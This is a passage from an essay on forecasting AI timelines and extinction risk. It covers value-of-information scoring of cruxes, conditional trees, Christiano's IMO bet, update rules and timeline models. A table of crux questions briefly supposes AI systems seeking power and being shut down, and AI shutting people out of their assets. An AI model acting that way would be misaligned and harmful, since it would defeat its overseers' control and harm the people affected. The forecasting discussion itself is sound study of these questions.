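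Timelines forecasters can still use these surveys. To calculate a likelihood ratio, they need the probability of a sign under each hypothesis, and forecasts that assume fast or slow progress are a step toward that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, the median expert expected Americans to report $35 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2028 if AI progress is slow, and $50 billion if it is rapid. A figure near $50 billion would then be some evidence for rapid progress. To calculate how much, a forecaster would need each expert's full range of expected losses, not just the midpoint.

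## Choosing questions by how much the answer would change a forecast

Conditional questions about AI are easy to write, but forecasting them carefully takes time, so forecasters need a way to choose which ones to forecast. One measure they can use is value of information (VOI), which is how far a person expects the answer to a question to move her forecast of the ultimate question. Expected rises and falls always cancel, so VOI counts a move in either direction as positive. A question has a high VOI if she is unsure of the answer and her forecast after a yes would be very different from her forecast after a no.

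The term comes from decision analysis, where it means how much better a decision would turn out if the decision maker learned the answer first. The Forecasting Research Institute's version for AI questions leaves out the decision and measures only the change in belief.

### How to calculate it

With C for the crux and U for the ultimate question, the formula is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U))

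KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question with an old forecast p and a new forecast q, it is:

KL(q ‖ p) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

A logarithmic scoring rule penalizes forecasters more heavily the less probability they gave to what happened. If the new forecast is right but someone keeps using the old one, the KL divergence is the extra penalty they would receive, on average, for not updating. It is zero if the two forecasts are the same. A change of a given number of percentage points produces a larger divergence near 0% or 100%, so a move from 1% to 6% has about nine times the divergence of a move from 25% to 30%. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the amount of information in one toss of a fair coin.

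A figure in bits is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to compare it with the most valuable answer possible, which is the answer to U itself. That answer is worth the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is now:

H(U) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Percent-of-maximum VOI is VOI divided by H(U). A score of 100% means learning the crux's answer would settle the ultimate question, and 0% means it would provide no information about that question.

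*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example from a project that brought together skeptics and people worried about AI. Their ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A worried forecaster puts this at 25% and gives some crux a 20% chance of happening. She will lower her forecast to 6.2% if the crux happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't.

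| Outcome | Chance | New forecast | KL divergence (bits) | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.178 | 0.0356 |
| It doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.008 | 0.0065 |

The last column adds up to 0.042 bits. The maximum is 0.811 bits, the entropy of a 25% forecast, so she expects the answer to remove about 5.2% of her uncertainty. Most of the value comes from the less likely outcome, because it would change her forecast more.

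Rosenberg and colleagues pair her with a skeptic who starts at 1%. His crux also has a 20% chance of happening, and his forecast would move to 3.37% if it did and 0.41% if it didn't. His crux scores less than 0.008 bits, under a fifth of her figure. But he had much less uncertainty to remove, so it reaches 9.5% of his maximum. Without that percentage, every question would seem worthless to people who are nearly certain.

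*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this quantity as the average fall in entropy once the answer is known. The average matters because a single answer can make a forecaster less certain. In the mail-order example, a profit would move her from 25% to 50%, leaving her less certain even though she has learned a lot. A failure would make her more certain, and her uncertainty averaged over the two outcomes can't rise.

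### Why dramatic events usually score low

The mail-order signpost, with its 30% chance of a yes, has a VOI of 0.097 bits, or 12% of the maximum.

Suppose the same forecaster considers a more spectacular event, in which a factory run entirely by robots builds a second factory like itself with no human help by the end of 2028. Seeing this would raise her forecast of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 95%. But she gives it only a 0.5% chance, and if it doesn't happen, her forecast will fall to about 24.6%. The question scores 1% because she is so unlikely to make the large update. Even if the event would raise her forecast to 100%, the score would be only 1.2%.

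The likelihood ratio gives the opposite ranking, at 57 for the factory and 3 for the mail-order business. The forecaster needs the ratio on the day she sees the factory, but she needs VOI when deciding what to watch, because VOI also takes into account how likely she is to see the factory.

An event can also have a low VOI because it is almost certain to happen, or because neither outcome would change the forecast much. VOI doesn't account for the money or effort needed to find the answer, or how long the answer will take to arrive.

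### The conditional trees study

To find questions about AI with a high value of information (VOI), McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute between May 2022 and October 2023. The ultimate question, as in the Metaculus series built on the study, was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, so all the VOI scores concern catastrophe, not the arrival of transformative AI.

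A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's forecast and branches at each intermediate event, with a new forecast at the end of each branch. The interviewers spent up to ten minutes explaining this, then asked for the person's probability of extinction and often for the main forces behind it. They asked the interviewee to brainstorm events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise their probability of extinction. The interviewee chose the best event or combined several, added detail, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. The interviewer then repeated the process for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. These dates didn't suit people who expected AI to progress quickly, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own. Each interview took about an hour, and anyone whose idea led to one of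 the highest-value questions would win $1,000.

People tended to propose dramatic, improbable events despite the 10% rule. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their technique encouraged this, and they regret not asking how likely each event was. Without that probability, neither the interviewer nor the interviewee could calculate a VOI during the conversation.

A separate team turned the ideas into 75 precise questions, sometimes changing a threshold to make the answer less predictable. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these quick estimates, along with colleagues' guesses about what worried experts would say, to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. Eleven worried experts also rated some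 of the questions, with four to six answering each one.

For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mainly because they had attracted the most users. One was about a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a machine will pass a Turing test before 2030. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a human. The table gives some average scores as a percentage of the maximum VOI.

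| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030 AI systems shut many people out of their assets, elections, housing or the like | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
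| By 2050 developers shut down an AI system because it was seeking power | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070 no AI system is both generally capable and, by several tests, safely aligned with human aims | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A machine passes the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| A machine matches human graduate students in a broad exam before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |
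| By 2030 AI systems do much of companies' purchasing on their own | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated in full were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters this could more easily have been chance (p = .10).

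The Turing test bet shows how a popular question can be uninformative. The superforecasters were quite unsure of the answer, giving the machine a 43% chance of passing, but a pass would have multiplied their probability of extinction by only 1.1 on average. People may follow such a question just because they're curious about the answer. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the platforms weren't trying to maximize VOI, so it's not very surprising that a deliberate search did better.

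The two groups interpreted the question about aligned AI differently. The worried experts thought that having no aligned AI by 2070 would make extinction more likely, while the superforecasters thought it would make extinction slightly less likely, perhaps because they took it as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. If so, they were treating the question partly as one about timelines.

### How much the result supports

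The top scores depend on very few people. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life by 2030, but said this would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that forecaster, the question scored 25% of the maximum. Such an unlikely event could score so high only because the forecaster considered extinction even less likely. By their numbers, half of the futures in which AI causes extinction include the earlier event. Without this forecaster, the question's average score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The top question also ranked first because of one strong opinion.

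No two questions' average scores differed by a statistically significant amount, so the ranking within the table is very uncertain. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the one-minute judgments and the 20-minute judgments that the same people made two months later was only 0.03. Every superforecaster who answered the revenue question in the first round gave it zero, but it ranked second in the second round. The correlation for later dates was 0.99, but this figure was due to the high scores, and for most of the low-scoring questions the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4.

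The comparison with the platforms was also uneven. Most of the interview questions had been filtered for high VOI, while the researchers picked the platform questions mainly for popularity. A fairer test would have filtered both sets, but the filter matched the final scores so poorly that it may not have given the interview questions much of an advantage. The researchers also adopted percent-of-maximum VOI only after collecting the data. This was sensible, because raw VOI is hard to interpret and penalizes people with very low forecasts, but the result would be stronger if they had fixed the measure beforehand.

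The choice of participants also limits the study. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through their funders and their own networks. They had hoped for a balance of long and short timelines and of high and low risk estimates, but 13 of the 21 experts put the probability of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The superforecasters who did the rating averaged 0.25%, and they weren't typical forecasters either, because they had just spent weeks debating AI risk with worried experts. The study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of skepticism.

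The task was hard. Many of the superforecasters' first answers implied a higher probability for the crux and extinction together than for extinction overall, which is impossible. The survey prompted them to revise these answers, but coherent forecasts can still be poor. At probabilities this low, a tiny absolute change in a forecast can multiply the score.

VOI also doesn't measure the direction of a change, and a forecaster can easily get the direction wrong. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, a reader asked why the experts thought a warning shot, meaning a lesser disaster caused by AI, would make extinction more likely, when it might instead frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of their projects, an overlapping group of worried experts had said that escalating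 warning shots that killed many people or did great damage would lower their forecasts.

Most importantly, the scores measure how far people expect their forecasts to move, and nobody yet knows whether they will. A follow-up survey in early 2024 suggests that their forecasts can also move for other reasons. Two of the seven superforecasters who took it had roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction since the previous July, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Recent events may have caused this, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have. If it was the exercise, their original forecasts were not very settled.

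I think the study is modest evidence that asking people for informative questions works better than choosing popular ones. It doesn't show that the advantage is ninefold, or that anyone should watch the events at the top of its table.

### Checking cruxes against real changes in belief

The interviews, writing and rating took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could do some of it. Molly Hickman and Rajashree Agrawal describe an early trial in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. At a 2023 forecasting conference, half the people in the room wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated the cruxes by making forecasts, without knowing that some came from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task. On average, the model's cruxes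 scored higher than the people's. The contest was very small, and the scores again measured expected updates.

Dai and colleagues measured how much market prices actually moved when cruxes resolved. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, excluding sports, crypto and weather, and gave eight language models up to ten news articles about each. Each model had to write one crux per question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. Another model used later news to determine whether and when the crux had resolved. The researchers then calculated the KL divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the average in the 24 hours after.

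This method can't measure the true VOI of a single crux, because only one of its two branches comes true. But averaged over many cruxes, the divergence is a fair estimate of the VOI, provided that prices don't drift predictably up or down after a crux resolves. Polymarket's prices were consistent with this condition, which is the conservation of expected evidence. On average, the price after a crux resolved was almost exactly the price before.

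The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per crux. Choosing a moment at random would have captured 0.007 bits. Choosing the best moment in hindsight would have captured 0.129, but that isn't a realistic target because many large price moves come from surprises or noise. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, while the other five did not do so reliably. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), and stronger models have come out since, so these results probably understate what AI can now do.

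High-scoring cruxes were also useful. When the researchers told three other models how Claude's cruxes had turned out, those models' average squared error on the original questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less. Many of its highest-scoring ones were about public announcements, which can move a market without being strong evidence of what will eventually happen.

Small differences in wording could determine whether a crux was informative. One market asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. Police arrested two people on October 25, and the market moved by 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, after traders had already adjusted, and DeepSeek-V3.1's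 crux captured only 0.002 bits. A crux with a stricter threshold may likewise resolve only after a timelines forecast has already moved.

This is better evidence than stated expectations, but it covers market questions about current events, with cruxes that resolve within a month. Other news may have caused some of the price moves. Running the same test on extinction by 2100 or transformative AI by 2040 would require a liquid market in that question whose price responds sensibly to news.

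### A tree for transformative AI

The method carries over to timelines more easily than the scores do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for catastrophe. Someone can expect AI to transform the economy soon and still expect humanity to survive, so evidence of progress in capabilities needn't change their view of the danger. But such questions are the obvious candidates for cruxes about when transformative AI will arrive.

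The following tree is invented. The mail-order forecaster, who puts transformative AI by 2040 at 25%, adds a second question, which is whether AI systems will have run a research lab for six months without human help by the end of 2031. She thinks this is much more likely if the mail-order business succeeds first, because both require AI systems to work for long periods without supervision.

| Mail-order profit by 2028? | Automated lab by 2031? | Chance of this branch | Transformative AI by 2040 |
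|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 75% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 40% |
| No | No | 60% | 10% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 25%, which matches her overall forecast. On its own, the lab question would move her forecast to 61% if the answer were yes and 13% if it were no, which is worth 19% of the maximum. The mail-order question is worth 12%. Knowing both answers would be worth 23%, less than the 31% sum of the two scores, because the first answer gives some information about the second.

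A list of the highest-scoring questions may therefore contain several versions of the same one. The tree avoids this because forecasters make a forecast for every combination of answers, but each added question doubles the work. The superforecasters who did this for four of the study's top questions had to consider 16 combinations. They put the probability of extinction at 10.7 times their average forecast if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did.

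A question can score highly because it nearly repeats the one being forecast. "Will transformative AI arrive by 2039?" would have an enormous VOI for a forecast about 2040, but the forecaster would have to wait until 2039 to learn that the answer was no. Hickman and Agrawal rule out cruxes whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question. That helps, but later questions still tend to score higher, because events closer to the outcome tend to reveal more about it. In the conditional trees study, the worried experts' scores averaged 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, against 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. Here the lab question scores higher than the mail-order business question but takes three years longer to resolve. If the forecaster has to make plans in 2029, the mail-order business question is better.

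Her scores will also change as answers arrive. If the business makes its profit, her forecast will rise to 50%, and the lab question will then be worth 0.19 bits. If it fails, her forecast will fall to 14% and the lab question will be worth only 0.05 bits, so she might do better to spend her time on a different question.

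## Stating update rules and likelihood ratios beforehand

After choosing a question, a forecaster has to decide how much each possible answer should change her views. If she writes this down before anyone knows the answer, she has an update rule. Few people have published update rules with numbers. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, set out what he would conclude if an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. He gave such a win an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

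### Christiano's numbers

Christiano wrote that a gold would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. It would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, where a hard takeoff is a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. He reasoned that a gold would make AI progress look less like a slow, smooth result of scaling up models and more like a result of where engineers put their effort.

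He didn't state likelihood ratios, but they follow from the odds before and after.

| Ultimate question | Before | After a gold | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% (1:3) | 40% (2:3) | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% (3:7) | 50% (1:1) | 2.3 |

His 8% forecast also lets us recover the two probabilities behind the first ratio:

P(gold | transformative AI by 2040) = 0.40 × 0.08 / 0.25 = 12.8%

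P(gold | no transformative AI by 2040) = 0.60 × 0.08 / 0.75 = 6.4%

So he thought a gold was unlikely in either world, but twice as likely in the faster one. Christiano gave no numbers for a failure, but the rule that today's forecast must equal the average of the possible later ones supplies them:

P(transformative AI by 2040 | no gold) = (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 = 23.7%

The same calculation lowers the probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 28.3%. The 1.3-point fall in Christiano's 25% forecast is too small to notice, especially as he had added "or something like that" to his 40%. But if a dozen unrelated signposts with these same probabilities had all failed, that forecast should have dropped to about 12%, so someone who ignored each small fall would end up far too high.

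By the formula in the previous section, the question's value of information is only 0.8% of the maximum, compared with 12% for the mail-order business, because Christiano was so confident that the answer would be no. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he listed several things it would provide little evidence about, including whether AI progress is continuous in crowded fields and whether extrapolating trends works. This list makes it harder for either side to claim afterward that the result vindicated their whole outlook.

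The rule also gave no exact number for an intermediate result. Christiano said he would make a "somewhat more limited" update if an AI won gold in only some of the years from 2022 to 2025 and couldn't solve the hardest problems. This happened in July 2025, when AI systems first reached the gold standard but none solved the hardest problem. His rule therefore implies only that his forecast should be between 25% and 40%.

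### Scoring two forecasters in bits

Christiano's post also has a rule for how much credit the winner should get. If two people give an event different probabilities and it happens, the winner's credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the higher probability to the lower. If it doesn't happen, the calculation uses the probabilities they gave to it not happening.

Gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

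No gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit, to Christiano

An observer might start out trusting the two men equally and average their forecasts. One bit means that after a gold he should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. After a failure he should give Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight, a smaller shift because both men expected a failure.

The scoring also gives each man a reason to state his probability precisely. Yudkowsky had originally said "at least 16%", and Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit if an AI won gold. In that case, Christiano asked him to name a higher number, which would also increase Christiano's gain if no AI won gold. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if he won and lost 0.44 if he didn't. They settled on exactly 16%.

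One such question provides little evidence about who forecasts better. If Christiano's 8% was right, he could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he could expect to gain about 0.05 bits. The better forecaster would have needed 20 to 25 unrelated questions like this one to expect a one-bit lead. Christiano called such updates "slow going" and wished he and Yudkowsky had a bigger portfolio of bets.

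One commenter thought even one bit was far too much, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would have multiplied the winner's weight by about 1.05 (0.07 bits) for a gold and by 1.005 for a failure. The commenter would also have given Yudkowsky more credit for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025, a distinction the scoring ignores. Another reader pointed out that the bet compared two people's few hours of thought, while everyone wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Christiano largely agreed, saying that neither of them had particularly careful views. He moved the doubling of weights to a footnote, where he wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, but he still endorsed the method in general.

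The objection seems right about trust but wrong about the score. The bit correctly measures how much better one Olympiad forecast was than the other. How much that should affect trust in a forecaster's AI timeline depends on whether he used the same reasoning for both the timeline and the Olympiad forecast, and neither man thought the two were closely linked. The link may be stronger for other tests. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, than people who expected it later. A FrontierMath score can therefore favor one group over the other, but only to the extent that their forecasts differed.

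### Counting the same evidence twice

Update rules are usually written one at a time, but the results often arrive together. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-standard results in July 2025. Once one company had succeeded, a close competitor's success was not very surprising, so the second result was weaker evidence than the first. Applying Christiano's ratio of 2 to both would overstate the evidence, multiplying odds of 1:3 by 4 to give a probability of 57%.

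The correct calculation uses the ratio for the second event given that the first has already happened:

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

Suppose that after one company wins gold, the other also wins 80% of the time if transformative AI is coming by 2040, and 75% of the time if it isn't. The second gold has a likelihood ratio of 80/75, or about 1.07. Together the two golds have a ratio of about 2.1, which raises the forecast from 25% to 42%. The second gold adds less than two percentage points, and the forecaster who counted it in full is 15 points too high.

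The overlap is usually smaller. In the earlier tree, the mail-order business had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the automated research lab, taken alone, had one of 4.7. Multiplying them gives 82% if both succeed, while the tree gives 75%. If both fail, multiplying gives 7% and the tree gives 10%. Double counting makes the forecast too extreme in whichever direction the evidence points.

AI signposts are especially prone to double-counting because most benchmarks test the same few models. When a better model comes out, its scores in mathematics, coding and science may all rise in the same week for the same reason. A forecaster with a separate rule for each benchmark could then update several times on what is really one piece of news. She can avoid this by writing one rule for the whole group, or by writing each rule assuming she already knows the earlier results.

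### Unexpected routes and earlier news

Christiano's 40% covered every way an AI might win gold, including some much less impressive than others. A commenter who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar competition, pointed out that specialized programs could solve most of the 2015 Olympiad. A system built for the purpose might have scored 35 of 42 points without coming near the ability needed for the hardest problem.

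When the IMO golds came, some people did interpret them differently depending on the method. In *thebayesian's Shortform*, thebayesian (2025) thought Google DeepMind's gold shouldn't be much of an update, since the problems were unusually easy and the company's specialized systems from the year before might have won gold too. But thebayesian was surprised that an ordinary reasoning model could do it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI said its system was such a model, an experimental language model that relied on general-purpose techniques.

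Christiano could have allowed for this in advance. Suppose he had split his 8% into a 3% chance that a general model would win first and a 5% chance that a specialized system would. He might then have promised to move to 50% in the first case and 34% in the second. The weighted average is still 40%, which matches what he published, but readers would also have known how far he would move on the result they got. Somebody would have to judge which kind of system won, though, and companies don't always reveal enough for that.

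The other difficulty is that a forecast can change between the promise and the result. Three and a half years passed between Christiano's post and the golds. If other progress had already raised a forecaster's probability from 25% to 50% by then, a promise to "move to 40%" would make her lower it on good news for AI. A likelihood ratio works better because it applies to her current forecast. A ratio of 2 would take her from 50% to 67%.

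But ratios can also go out of date. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at this level before the 2025 contest. That May, Google had announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think model had solved a medium-hard problem from the USA's olympiad. For anyone who had followed these results, a gold was likely in both the fast world and the slow one, so its ratio was close to 1.

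This is a fair reason for not updating in July 2025, but only for people who had already updated. In July 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver standard, and traders on Manifold soon put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at 69%. Someone who accepted that probability and applied Christiano's rule literally should have been at 0.69 × 40 + 0.31 × 23.7, or about 35%. The gold would then have added only five points. Someone who was still at 25% in summer 2024 and called the gold unsurprising a year later would never have made the update.

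The example also exposes a problem with Christiano's rule that he wouldn't update on a silver medal. The rule works if silver is the best result by the deadline, but the silver in July 2024 made a gold the following year much more likely, so he had reason to update then.

### What Christiano concluded

Christiano confirmed that the bet had resolved in Yudkowsky's favor. He doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he then changed his forecast for 2040, or by how much.

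Christiano's expectations have changed since 2022, when he gave transformative AI only a 25% chance of arriving in the next 18 years. In September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He attributed his increased concern about losing control of AI to the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment, and did not mention the Olympiad. Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel's *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

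So much else happened in those years that nobody can tell from these statements how the gold affected his forecast. A short note in July 2025 giving his forecast just before and just after the result would have shown whether he followed his rule and, perhaps more interestingly, whether he still thought it made sense.

### Update rules from 2025 and 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, came closer to completing the exercise. In July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, he predicted that its time horizon would be 2.75 hours. Time horizon is a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of the longest task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Greenblatt said a result above six hours would suggest that very fast progress was likely to continue, and a result below the trend would be a strong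 argument against it. He warned that a below-trend result would be harder to recognize, since METR's tests can't easily distinguish a two-hour horizon from a three-hour one.

GPT-5 scored 2 hours and 17 minutes. In August, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of AI fully automating AI research and development by the start of 2029 to about 15%, from 25% at the start of the year. The probability for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 0.53 and 0.82. It makes sense that the probability for the earlier date fell more, because a year without a dramatic jump counts most against the scenarios that need one soon.

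The July statement gave directions without sizes, so it can't show whether the August update was as large as it should have been. One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run and not as capable as possible. Greenblatt was drawing on the whole year's results. But in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability for the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.4, which more than reversed the August update. The evidence may really have pointed one way and then the other, but the reversal is a reason to suspect that the evidence behind the August update deserved a ratio closer to 1.

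Greenblatt published another conditional update in April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the speedup in the title were real, he would expect powerful AI much sooner. An update rule like this is of little use if the forecaster doesn't believe the reported number that would trigger it. Anthropic had reported a figure of this size for its Mythos Preview model, but Greenblatt couldn't tell what the company meant by productivity. On one straightforward reading, the figure means that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. Employees who say they feel four times as productive may mean something much weaker.

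Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, had clear results but no rule for updating on them. In January 2026 she made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. By August she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she declined to mechanically raise her probabilities of more extreme milestones. Her reasons were that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and that people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

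Both are good reasons for a smaller update, but she knew both in January. If she had written then that fast progress on these tasks would have a likelihood ratio of, say, 1.3, readers could tell that she had discounted the evidence before she saw the results.

### Timeline models as update rules

A quantitative timeline model is a more elaborate update rule. The forecaster decides in advance how to calculate an arrival date from measurements, so new measurements change the date automatically. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has such a model and revised its forecasts several times in 2026.

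The model forecasts, among other things, the arrival of an "automated coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version relied on METR's time horizons and required estimates of how long the horizon was, how fast it was doubling, and how long it would have to be for an automated coder.

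The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the reasons were mechanical, as METR had released a new version of its measurements and new models had continued the fast trend. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

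A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose the horizon is now one working hour and doubles at a steady rate, and a working year has 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is then 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts the 50 months to 44. The real model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to accelerate. The six-month reduction from lowering the requirement comes from a judgment that the model's formula didn't require. It may involve some double counting, since Opus 4.6's measured performance was already in the trend. Kokotajlo's impression should have counted separately only to the extent that Opus 4.6 was better in practice than its METR score suggested.

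The choice of formula can matter far more than any new measurement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project's model uses 33, and criticizes the larger model for being extremely sensitive to one parameter. That parameter controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Changing it while keeping the same data could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

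### Changing the model

The AI Futures Project's next update addressed this weakness. The team acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It gave uplift the most weight.

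The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32, the figure from the full model, adds less than four months, so uncertainty about the requirement matters much less than it did with time horizons. Uncertainty about the current uplift matters a great deal, as the following calculation shows.

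| Estimate of current uplift | Where it comes from | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |

The disputed number is now one that researchers could measure with better studies, which is an improvement over a parameter nobody can observe until the trend has changed.

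The forecasts became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date, and became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods would be, because the same person chose the inputs to all three, and time horizons, uplift and revenue all depend largely on how good the same coding models are. If progress in those models stalled, all three forecasts would probably be wrong.

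There is fairly good evidence that the team did not replace the formula to escape an unwelcome result, which would have broken the commitment. In April, before the change, the team told a reader that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend, and that revenue might work too. The old method is still available on the model's website, so anyone can see what date it gives. The authors also tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing their inputs, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his.

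The model was never fully binding, because each author adjusts its output. One thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Lifland had similarly adjusted the output of the model behind *AI 2027*. It gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but he chose 2030 and now thinks his own date was better. This favors keeping some judgment, provided that forecasters publish the model's number next to their own, as these authors do.

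The same update made a less noticeable but more troubling change. The team announced that its forecasts would now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, though some authors hadn't been allowing for them. The new wording is clearer, but it makes the forecasts conditional. If governments slow AI development and no automated coder appears by 2030, the earlier forecasts will look too early, but the newer ones will remain untested because their assumption didn't hold.

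## Finding cruxes through adversarial collaboration

Two people can each choose good signposts and write careful update rules, yet still disagree just as much once the outcomes are known. An adversarial collaboration is a joint project, often with a neutral moderator, meant to prevent this. Each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly, and then the two sides agree in advance on what evidence would bring their views closer together.

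### Value of discrimination

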